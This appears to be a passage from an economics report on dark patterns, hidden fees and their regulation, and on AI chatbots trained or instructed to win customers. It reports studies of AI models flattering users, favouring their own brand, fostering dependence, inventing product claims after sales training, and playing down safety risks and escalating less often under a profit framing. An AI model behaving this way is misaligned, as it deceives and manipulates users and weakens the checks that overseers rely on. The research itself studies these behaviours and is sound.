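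Manipulation may also give large firms a small advantage. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie consent banners they saw on real websites. Without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual tricks had smaller effects. Larger and better-known firms got consent somewhat more often. A rule or design that requires consent for data can therefore favour them slightly, even if every firm uses the same banner.

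### Why the patterns survive

Dark patterns may be common because competition fails to remove them, or because there is too little competition to do so. Users may also not mind them, or each one may do too little harm for anyone to act on it. These explanations can overlap, and they call for different evidence.

Researchers would need to watch the same market before and after new sellers enter to tell whether dark patterns persist because competition is too weak or because competition doesn't remove them. For example, they could compare an airline's baggage fees and checkout pages on routes that a competitor has just joined with those on routes with no new competitor. If the extra charges fell or became easier to see, the earlier problem was probably too little competition. If only the headline price fell, customers would get some of their money back, but the manipulation would remain. The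 study of Portuguese driving schools, where competition lowered only the basic fee, comes closest to this test.

That result and StubHub's return to hidden fees support the view that more competition is not enough, at least for charges that customers don't expect. But driving schools serve local customers who may choose a school only once, and StubHub is a single large marketplace. Stronger competition might still work where people buy often and compare carefully.

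Hidden fees did not make StubHub buyers less likely to return, which gives some support to the idea that users don't mind. But buyers may also return because they have forgotten the fee or expect other sites to be no better. Kugler and colleagues' experiment is more informative because the researchers knew what half of the participants were trying to do and could see the designs hindering them. The participants' anger in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment also suggests that people mind aggressive manipulation when they notice it.

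A better test would be to let people use both versions of a service, explain the difference, and then record which one they choose and how much they would pay for it. If most were indifferent, the dark pattern would be a nuisance at worst. If they preferred the honest version but had not previously left the manipulative one, it is more likely that they stayed because they were unaware of the difference or because switching was too much trouble.

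The argument that the harm is small is harder to dismiss. Alma Economics found that the typical mandatory fee was 6% of the product's price and the typical optional fee was 14%. It estimated that these fees lead UK consumers to spend an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion a year. That is roughly £9 to £51 per person in a population of about 68 million. The estimate covers extra spending rather than lost welfare, but it also leaves out the time people waste comparing prices.

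Few people will go to much trouble to save £9 a year, though it adds up to hundreds of millions of pounds for the companies. This helps explain why consumers put up with dark patterns, but it doesn't mean competition has dealt with the problem. Some people also lose much more than the average, for instance by paying for a subscription they cannot work out how to cancel. Data on each person's total losses across many firms would show how concentrated the losses are.

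The evidence suggests that competition does little to curb mild manipulation that customers overlook or soon forget. There is less evidence on whether it curbs severe manipulation, which might anger customers enough to make firms hold back. Studies of existing websites can't easily measure that restraint, because they count the designs firms use and not the ones they rejected.

There are few well-documented cases of a company abandoning a dark pattern because of its customers or rivals. StubHub did the opposite and adopted one. SeatGeek was showing full prices by default in September 2018, when Ticketmaster, Airbnb and eBay were adding fees later, so an honest seller could at least survive alongside the others. But Blake and colleagues did not find out why SeatGeek chose this policy or whether the policy won it customers. The clearest case of a dark pattern disappearing is the consent banner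 with only an accept button, which disappeared after fines.

### Audits of chatbots

A chatbot can use dark patterns without buttons or countdown timers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI models from five companies with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of undesirable behaviour. Other AI models judged the replies and, on average, found the behaviour in 48% of conversations. Human experts reviewed samples of these judgements.

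That average doesn't measure how often the models manipulated people for profit. One of the six categories was willingness to produce harmful material, such as advice on committing crimes. The most common behaviour, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text the user had asked the model to summarise or rewrite. This can mislead users but often brings the company no obvious benefit.

Three other categories are more clearly commercial. Brand bias means favouring the company's own products. Sycophancy means flattering users or favouring views they already hold, though the test mainly measured dishonest agreement. User retention means encouraging a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The table gives the range across each company's models.

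| Company | Models | All six categories | Brand bias | Sycophancy | User retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 30–36% | 10–22% | 1–4% | 41–84% |
| Google | 3 | 48–56% | 25–41% | 7–16% | 78–91% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 48–61% | 31–64% | 9–26% | 65–95% |
| Mistral | 2 | 56–59% | 1–8% | 23–32% | 65–93% |
| Meta | 1 | 61% | 26% | 24% | 97% |

Models from the same company tended to have similar overall scores, which Kran and colleagues think may reflect the company's values and safety policies. Competition had evidently not pushed all five companies to the same standard, good or bad. The companion apps' farewell messages also varied between companies. But DarkBench has no data on which models users chose or left, so we can't tell whether Anthropic gained or lost customers because of its lower scores.

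A company's models can also do well in one category and badly in another. Mistral's models showed almost no brand bias but were among the most sycophantic, and one of Anthropic's models encouraged friendship in 84% of the relevant conversations. A customer who switched companies to avoid one kind of manipulation might get more of another.

The exact figures may not be reliable. The prompts deliberately invited bad behaviour, so ordinary conversations would probably contain less of it. The AI judges were also not entirely neutral. Google's Gemini, for example, rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other judges did. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

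Kran and colleagues also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbot products. These instructions matter a great deal when a business uses another company's model to serve its customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 websites already use chatbots from outside suppliers. It examines what happens when a business tells its chatbot to steer vulnerable customers, and whether an auditor can detect this from the conversation alone. The researchers built a set of test conversations with 15 models from five families.

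Developers train models to give a business's instructions priority over a customer's. A model that behaves well in DarkBench could therefore behave differently in a shop's chatbot, and the customer would have no easy way to know. Competition between model developers might reward the model that follows a shop's instructions most faithfully, since the shop pays for it.

To find out whether customers notice such steering, researchers have to measure what people notice separately from what they do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment designed to do this. Each task places five dark patterns at fixed points in an otherwise natural conversation with an AI. After each one, the participant either chooses between named brands or decides whether to accept the AI's suggestion. Participants can also flag any message they find manipulative. The flags help distinguish people who would look the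 same in sales figures. Someone who follows a suggestion without flagging it may have missed the manipulation, while someone who flags it and follows it anyway may not mind, or may find it hard to refuse.

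## What happens when hidden charges are banned or disclosed

A ban on a hidden charge can show whether competition makes firms return the money from that charge to customers, because researchers can observe how the firms' other prices change. Counting dark patterns doesn't show this. If firms had been returning the money through a low headline price, that price should rise by about as much as the lost charge. If they had been keeping it, the headline price should rise by less or not at all.

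### Reading competition from a ban

The table shows the effect of banning the additional price in the earlier example. The product costs 100 to supply, the normal markup is 10, and every buyer overlooks the additional price of 30.

| Market | Total before the ban | Total after | Rise in headline price | Buyer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 80 + 30 = 110 | 110 | 30 | 0 |
| Competing firms with a price floor of 95 | 95 + 30 = 125 | 110 | 15 | 15 |
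| Monopolist | 150 + 30 = 180 | 150 | 0 | 30 |

A ban on hidden charges can help naive buyers even when the headline price rises enough to replace all the lost revenue. Suppose half the buyers are sophisticated and there is no price floor. Before the ban, naive buyers pay 125 and sophisticated buyers pay 95. Afterwards, everyone pays 110. Buyers as a group save nothing, but naive buyers no longer subsidize sophisticated ones.

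Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, argue that a ban can lower total costs only if competition is imperfect and buyers at least partly overlook the charge. Buyers who noticed it would respond only to the total, so firms could move the charge into another price. But ordinary market power is not enough to prevent a full offset, since the competing firms in the first row earn a markup of 10 and still raise their headline price by the full 30. Something else has to stop firms from competing by using the hidden revenue to lower headline prices, such as a price floor or, as in Johnen's model, private knowledge of which customers pay the charge.

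### The CARD Act

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 limited two common fees. From February 2010, card issuers could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if the customers had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, issuers generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

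Congress left small-business cards out of the law, even though most banks run them from the same units as consumer cards and judge applicants by the same personal credit scores. Agarwal and colleagues used this exemption to separate the law's effects from those of the financial crisis. They compared how fees changed on the two kinds of card, using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. Fees and interest on both had moved in parallel before the law, so the small-business cards give a reasonable picture of what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

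Fees on consumer cards fell by an amount equal to 1.6% of balances a year, or $22.58 per account. For people with credit scores below 660, they fell by 5.3% of balances, or $57.69 per account. Banks still let many customers exceed their limits, but mostly stopped charging them for it.

Interest charges did not rise to make up the difference. The best estimate of the offset was about zero, and the researchers could rule out an offset above 61% with 95% confidence. They also found no increase in interest on new accounts or in other fees, and no cut in credit limits. Applying the estimate to all US credit card balances gives savings of $11.9 billion a year.

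Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, cite Agarwal and colleagues for the claim that 66% of lost fees moved into other prices after actual fee regulation. That share is above the upper limit of Agarwal and colleagues' confidence interval for the offset.

The result is strong evidence that competition had not been returning all the fee money to cardholders. Profits before the law also support this conclusion. Borrowers with credit scores below 620 paid fees worth 23% of their balances each year, and banks made a profit of 7.9% of balances on them even after heavy losses from unpaid debts. Banks had good reason to compete for these borrowers, yet competition had left much of the profit in place. The return on equity across all cards exceeded 10%, more than five times the average for the financial sector at the time.

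The study covers only about two years of prices after the law, so it can't rule out slower responses, such as new kinds of fees or banks leaving the market. Banks might also have kept interest rates down for fear of further regulation. Agarwal and colleagues think this unlikely, because the industry's main lobby group was publicly claiming that the law had raised interest charges.

Other fee limits have produced larger offsets. When the US capped the fees that banks collect from shops on debit card payments, banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue elsewhere, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. When some cities capped the commissions that delivery apps take from restaurants, the apps raised their delivery fees for consumers, according to Platform Papers' *Regulating Powerful Platforms*. These are weaker tests of whether firms return hidden charges, because shops and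 restaurants paid the capped fees and presumably knew about them. But they show how a company that serves two groups can move a charge from one to the other.

### When firms keep the fee but have to show it

Many newer laws let firms charge what they like as long as they advertise the full price. California's SB 478, in force since July 2024, requires most advertised prices to include every mandatory charge except certain taxes and shipping. The law doesn't limit prices, according to the California Attorney General's *SB 478* page. Airbnb had shown US users the nightly rate first, with an option to see the total. To comply with the law, it began showing Californians the total before taxes from the start (Skift, 2024).

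Two studies from 2026 examine such changes in short-term rentals. Jiwon Yang studies how guests and hosts responded to SB 478, and Ginger Zhe Jin, Liad Wagman and Jingyi Xing study price transparency, market turnover and consumer welfare. Huang and Xiao cite both for the conclusion that mandatory all-in pricing "shifts, rather than destroys, fee revenue".

In January 2019, under pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began showing total prices to users in the EU but not elsewhere. In *Cleanin' It Up*, Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026) studied London listings that relied on EU guests to different degrees. Hosts with many EU guests cut their cleaning fees relative to other hosts, but only by about 1% to 1.5%. An earlier version of the study, *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, estimated the cut at 2% to 4%.

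The change had a larger effect on some nightly rates. About 27% of London listings never charged a cleaning fee. Suppose one of them costs £100 a night, and a similar flat nearby costs £90 plus a cleaning fee that works out at £20 a night. The first flat looks £10 more expensive until guests see the total, then £10 cheaper. Its host can raise the price and still undercut the neighbour. Tran and colleagues found that the quarter of listings whose relative price improved the most raised their rates by 6% to 7% compared with the others.

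After Airbnb began showing cleaning fees upfront, some hosts raised their charges. Many of them had probably not realised how much their competitors were charging, so disclosure informed sellers as well as buyers. The increases came mainly from less professional hosts, and there was no similar change in New York, where Airbnb still hid the fees. Guests who had overlooked cleaning fees could now compare flats properly, but those who had already found the cheap flats without fees paid more.

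This result is encouraging for market incentives. Before the change, a host who included cleaning in the nightly rate looked expensive, but afterwards that host could compete on equal terms and even earn more. However, the study compares some listings with others, so it doesn't show whether the average guest paid more or less in total.

Clear prices also save buyers time. In Mahoney's *The California CARS Act will save consumers an estimated $234 million annually*, a group of economists estimate the effects of a California law that bans hidden fees and bait-and-switch offers by car dealers starting in October 2026. They expect it to save buyers 8.5 million hours and $234 million in search costs a year. These forecasts were made before the law took effect, but they include saved time, which price comparisons miss.

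### Why disclosure and education often disappoint

The CARD Act also required monthly statements to show how long it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments, and how much to pay each month to clear it in three years. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of customers paying about the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest, about one two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved.

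One reason may be that people who bank online rarely open their statements, so a more visible warning might have worked better. But people can still misunderstand a price they have seen. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that investors misjudge the annual management fees of mutual funds even though funds must disclose them. Investors seem to understand upfront fees better. Fund documents state the annual fee as a percentage, but investors have to work out what it will cost them over decades.

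Even when consumer education works, it can make other customers worse off. Kosfeld and Schüwer (2017), in *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education*, model banks with some customers who overlook add-on prices. They find that education is unlikely to make banks disclose all their prices and more likely to make them treat naive and sophisticated customers differently. Customers who learn make better decisions, but banks raise prices for others, and total welfare can fall.

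The losses can outweigh the gains even when firms treat naive and sophisticated customers the same. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, when education cuts the naive share of guests from 80% to 60%, the 20 in every 100 who learned gain $6 each. The other 80, including those who were already sophisticated, lose $4 each.

A price cap works better in this example. Avoiding the add-ons takes effort equivalent to $10, so if the law capped their price at $10, guests would have no reason to avoid them. Hotels would charge $90 for the room and $10 for the add-ons. Starting from 80% naive guests, the average cost per guest, including the value of their effort, would fall from $102 to $100 because nobody would spend effort on avoidance. Sophisticated guests would lose $6 each, while naive guests would save $4 each. But a regulator would need to know roughly how much that effort is worth in dollars,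 and a cap set below the cost of supplying the add-on could make hotels drop it.

Balzer and Young find that a monopolist may exploit people more deeply after an education campaign, which is another reason for caution. These models show that a programme's effect on the people it teaches can be a poor guide to its effect on the market. None of them implies that education usually does harm.

### What the law now requires

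The FTC's rule on unfair or deceptive fees has applied since May 2025 to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including hotels. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops serve AI buyers, sellers that advertise a price must disclose the total. The total can leave out government charges and shipping, but sellers must disclose these before the buyer agrees to pay. Fortune linked the rule to Airbnb's decision to show full prices worldwide.

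Under the rule, a hotel that includes its resort fee in the room rate no longer loses naive guests to rivals that add the fee later. But hotels can still leave optional extras such as parking or the minibar out of the rate, and these are the charges the curse of debiasing applies to. The rule also doesn't cover most of the economy, including AI subscriptions.

The FTC began considering a similar rule for food delivery in April 2026. ICLE (2026), a think tank's comment on the plan, argues that the agency hasn't yet shown how common the problem is, what consumers expect, or that the benefits would exceed the costs. Governments can also reverse fee limits. According to Fortune, the US has rolled back newer caps on credit card late fees and overdraft fees.

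Subscriptions show how uncertain such rules can be. The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC can still sue under an older law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. The FTC has also used its existing powers against Cleo AI, a money-management app, over its subscription practices, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2026).

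Penalties deter a company only if they are large enough to make up for the cases regulators miss. If a hidden charge earns $100 million and there is a one in four chance of getting caught, the company expects to profit unless getting caught costs it at least $400 million. Having to refund the $100 million would not deter it.

Making cancellation easier may also raise prices. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) models a company that earns money from people who forget to cancel free trials. When the law makes cancelling easier, the company shortens its trials and relies less on forgetting. If its satisfied customers are not very sensitive to price, it also charges them more. They would be losing a discount that forgetful customers had paid for.

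The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the harm must be significant, the ban is hard to apply to mild manipulation, which competition also seems least able to remove. For example, a companion app that once delays a user who is trying to say goodbye would be unlikely to cause enough harm. But the ban also covers harm to groups, so regulators could try to argue that many small losses add up to significant harm.

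The planned Digital Fairness Act could cover more of these cases, since the European Commission intends it to address dark patterns, addictive design and subscription traps. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so as of December 2026 the Act does not bind any company.

### Whether enforcement helps or replaces the market

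Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, has called its recent cases "market-reinforcing", Mondaq reports. The argument is that honest firms can't win customers on price while their rivals can advertise a false one. StubHub gave up honest pricing after finding that hiding its fees earned more. A rule that binds every seller removes the incentive to hide fees and lets sellers compete on total price. The London hosts who had never charged a cleaning fee benefited in this way.

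The opposing argument is that people who expect the law to protect them may pay less attention and learn less, which would make them easier to exploit when a company invents a charge the law doesn't cover. Critics of the CARD Act compared fee limits to Whac-A-Mole, in which each banned charge comes back in another form. Consumers and rival firms can also respond to a new trick without waiting for a regulator to update the rules. AI shopping agents might strengthen that response, since hidden fees almost disappeared in some of Huang and Xiao's simulated markets.

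The CARD Act provides some evidence on both concerns. If high late fees had been teaching people to pay on time, late payments should have become more common when the fees fell. Agarwal and colleagues found no such increase, which suggests that, at least in this market, the fees raised money but did little to teach people to avoid them. The researchers also found no sign of new charges replacing the old ones in the period they studied.

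Companies that sell attention or companionship would be harder to regulate in this way. A regulator can cap a late fee at $25 or require a website to display it, but there is no comparable figure to cap or display for the extra hours a person spends with a chatbot. The price-floor example suggests that banning a harmful way of earning money from users of a free AI service could leave them better off, because the company had not been returning all of that money through a lower price. But if the service depended on that money, the company might start charging for it or shut it down.

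## AI trained to win customers: sales pitches, flattery and companionship

A chatbot can learn to exploit customers without anyone at the company planning it. Developers adjust AI models based on people's responses, such as which of two answers they choose, which answers they rate highly, and whether they come back the next day. Companies that compete for users have good reason to rely on these responses, which predict who will buy or stay. But the responses also reflect users' mistakes. A shopper who believes a false claim may choose the sales pitch that contains it, and someone who enjoys hearing that they were right in an argument may rate that answer highly.

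Take a model that puts a false claim in 2% of its sales pitches. Its developer shows shoppers pairs of pitches and retrains the model to imitate the ones they choose. If a false pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time, about 2.4% of the retrained model's pitches will contain a false claim, and after ten rounds about 11% will. If shoppers are alert enough that the false pitch wins only 40% of the time, ten rounds will cut the share to about 0.2%. In general, if a share *p* of pitches are false and a false pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*, the share of false pitches among the winners is

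*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*,

which is more than *p* whenever *w* is above one half. The developer doesn't need to have any view about honesty. Training spreads the false claims that win sales and weeds out the ones that lose them.

### Sales pitches for simulated shoppers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of this kind of training on two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronic products. Each model wrote competing pitches for each product. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty shoppers with different life stories, who each wrote down their thoughts and picked a favourite pitch.

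El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most shoppers preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each shopper thought of the pitches. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models write pitches for 1,024 new products and compete for the simulated shoppers. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentation. For one watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning praised the case's "high-quality materials", and the one trained with text feedback described the case as silicone, a material the product description doesn't mention.

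| Model and training | Contests won against untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases but stayed below 3%. The 14% rise for Llama amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand, and even that is uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the checks flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the other check. Qwen's rise is larger and more consistent, at least with rejection fine-tuning, but Qwen gained almost no sales, so the extra false claims can't have helped sales much.

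The evidence is stronger with a second group of simulated shoppers, whom El and Zou described by age, income and education instead of by life story. After text feedback, Llama won 57.1% of contests, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every check. Qwen won 57.8%, but its misrepresentation rate barely changed, from 1.17% to 1.23%. Getting better at selling therefore does not always make a model much less honest.

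The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the second comes from text feedback. El and Zou also trained the models to write election messages. For that task, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. The abstract's figures for a third task, writing social media posts, do all come from one run.

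In that run, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% before training to 4.79% afterwards, the 188.6% increase reported in the abstract. But on the same task, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular. With the second audience, disinformation in election messages did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales, populism in elections and disinformation in social media posts rose on average with both audiences, though disinformation in posts fell in five of the eight runs.

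In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, about the same rate as the simulated shoppers. But these participants only read descriptions. Like the simulated shoppers, they couldn't open the box, find that the case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up claims because they can draw on other knowledge. The experiment also leaves out returns, reviews and repeat purchases, which are the main ways a market punishes a lying seller. Its results are therefore a better guide to claims that buyers never check, or to products whose faults take a long time to appear, like the "glossy" ones described by Acemoglu and colleagues.

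Suppliers of AI models can also limit this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, its safety checks blocked the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

### Telling a model to make a profit

A company can also change a model's judgement without retraining it, by adding a sentence about what the business wants. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the job of financial operations assistant at a fictional consumer products manufacturer. Each model read a document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In one case, a laboratory test had put a chemical exactly on the boundary between two classes of eye irritant, and the company's regulatory manager favoured the class that requires weaker warnings.

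In some of the trials, the models also received a paragraph making profitability their primary objective. It included warnings against both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks, but no instruction to play anything down. In 3,600 trials, this paragraph made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassuring explanation. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning, but they were more likely to use financial arguments to dismiss it.

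The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini moved by more than 15 points, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly moved. Developers can evidently build models that resist this pressure, but it is less clear whether they profit from doing so, because the businesses that buy these models may not know which ones resist it, or may prefer one that doesn't.

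In a follow-up with four of the models, So found that telling a model to maximise growth or efficiency, or to use sound business judgement, had about the same effect as telling it to maximise profit. An instruction to put safety first had no measurable effect. The change therefore seems to come from a general business framing, which would affect a monopolist's AI as much as a competitor's. The experiment doesn't test whether competition makes the effect worse, but it does illustrate how customers could end up with a weaker warning on a product without anyone at the company deciding to hide anything.

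### Whether users want flattery

Users enjoy sycophancy, so competition could encourage it even if every company tells the truth about its products. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people who answered the same requests for advice. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. These rates are much higher than those in DarkBench, which used a narrower definition of sycophancy.

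Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also liked it better. In the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to make their models less sycophantic.

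However, the other chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint. Few companies would sell such a product. The experiment shows that people prefer an AI that takes their side to one that sides against them, but they might like a neutral one just as much.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many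 users thus seem to know they are giving up some objectivity, or at least don't choose a chatbot for its objectivity.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for still more flattery. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to an ordinary chatbot, for others they talked to a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, and for the rest they used no chatbot.

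The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The differences are small, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are evidence against the idea that a company can always win users by flattering them more.

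The studies fit together better when we look at what each one compared.

| Study | Alternative to the sycophantic AI | Subject | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that took the other side | A past conflict of their own | The sycophantic AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a challenging AI | A personal situation | The sycophantic AI, for 54.6% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary AI, already sycophantic | 30 economic decisions | The ordinary AI, by a little |

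Users may prefer a mildly sycophantic AI to both a critical one and an extremely sycophantic one. The subject probably matters too. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn a bonus for a good decision, which gave them a reason to want accurate advice. Someone going over an old quarrel gets no such bonus and may care more about feeling that they behaved well.

### Whether companies are competing to flatter

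Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the version that participants had liked less. They also found no significant upward trend in sycophancy after 2024, although newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones if companies were competing to flatter their users.

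This is good evidence against a race to the bottom, at least for the kinds of decision the researchers studied. The test covered only each model's first reply, and every model got the same background instructions, whereas companies write their own for their products. The test also left out quarrels, loneliness and other personal subjects on which flattery is likely to be most welcome.

Competition may have failed to align these models with their users even without a race towards more sycophancy. All 102 models leaned towards the user's existing view, so no company in the sample had found it worthwhile to offer a balanced model. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of sycophancy that users like. That level could still be higher than the one that serves users best.

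How much harm flattery does depends on what users would have done otherwise. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, compared with no conversation, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected people to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect in either direction, so the extra flattery cancelled out most of what users gained from the conversation.

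Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and allow for it, as a shopper might discount a salesman's enthusiasm. People who used AI at least weekly benefited more from its advice than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. These users would be sophisticated in the terms used for hidden charges, while Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have been closer to naive. They described the sycophantic and critical chatbots as objective and fair about equally often.

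The harm may also take more than one conversation to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and some of them discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower than people with a neutral chatbot did (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. The difference is modest, but users would struggle to trace it to the chatbot, and each conversation left them feeling better than one with a neutral chatbot would have.

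### Flattery as a way to avoid checks

Companies might have a reason to make their AI sycophantic even if users didn't enjoy it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that advertises how reliable its AI is in one area, such as mathematics. A user with a legal question doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable on law. The company wants the user to think it is, because users choose the assistant they think is best.

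Competition to appear reliable would seem, at first, to lead to the opposite of flattery. Suppose a user believes that a diet typically takes off 2 kg, and the AI's evidence points to 10 kg. An AI with very reliable evidence might give that evidence a weight of 0.9 and the user's belief a weight of 0.1, and answer 9.2 kg. A less reliable AI that gives each a weight of 0.5 would honestly answer 6 kg. Answers far from what the user expected are therefore a sign of reliability, so a company with a weaker AI has a reason to exaggerate the difference. If users never checked, the company's best policy in this example would be to multiply the difference by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34, and answer 7.4 kg. Checking answers at random reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

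People are more likely to check an answer that surprises them than one that confirms what they thought. Checks tend to expose a less reliable AI, because even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. In the diet example, a single check would typically cut the user's odds that the AI is as good as advertised by more than two-thirds. The company can avoid some of these checks by keeping answers closer to what users already believe. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy, and Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers.

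The model predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. It should disappear where the AI is almost as reliable as advertised, and also where it has almost no knowledge of the topic. It should spread as the advertised standard rises. Companies that compete by announcing better and better test scores could therefore make sycophancy more common, because each announcement raises the standard they have to meet on subjects they didn't test.

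The theory still needs testing. It assumes that a company chooses its policy deliberately when it trains the AI, and that users know what the policy is. But it suggests that asking users what they enjoy may not reveal every incentive to flatter them. It also suggests that users could counter flattery by checking some of the answers they agree with, which doesn't depend on their resisting praise.

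### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users so lavishly that many complained in public. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Cheng and Reshidi note that the company partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users had apparently rewarded flattery in individual answers but disliked it once it became pervasive. This is the process described at the start of this section, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

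Customers' complaints, and perhaps the fear of losing customers, did correct the problem, but it was unusually visible. Milder flattery may provoke as little backlash as the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. No company has withdrawn a product over the ordinary level of sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann measured in every model.

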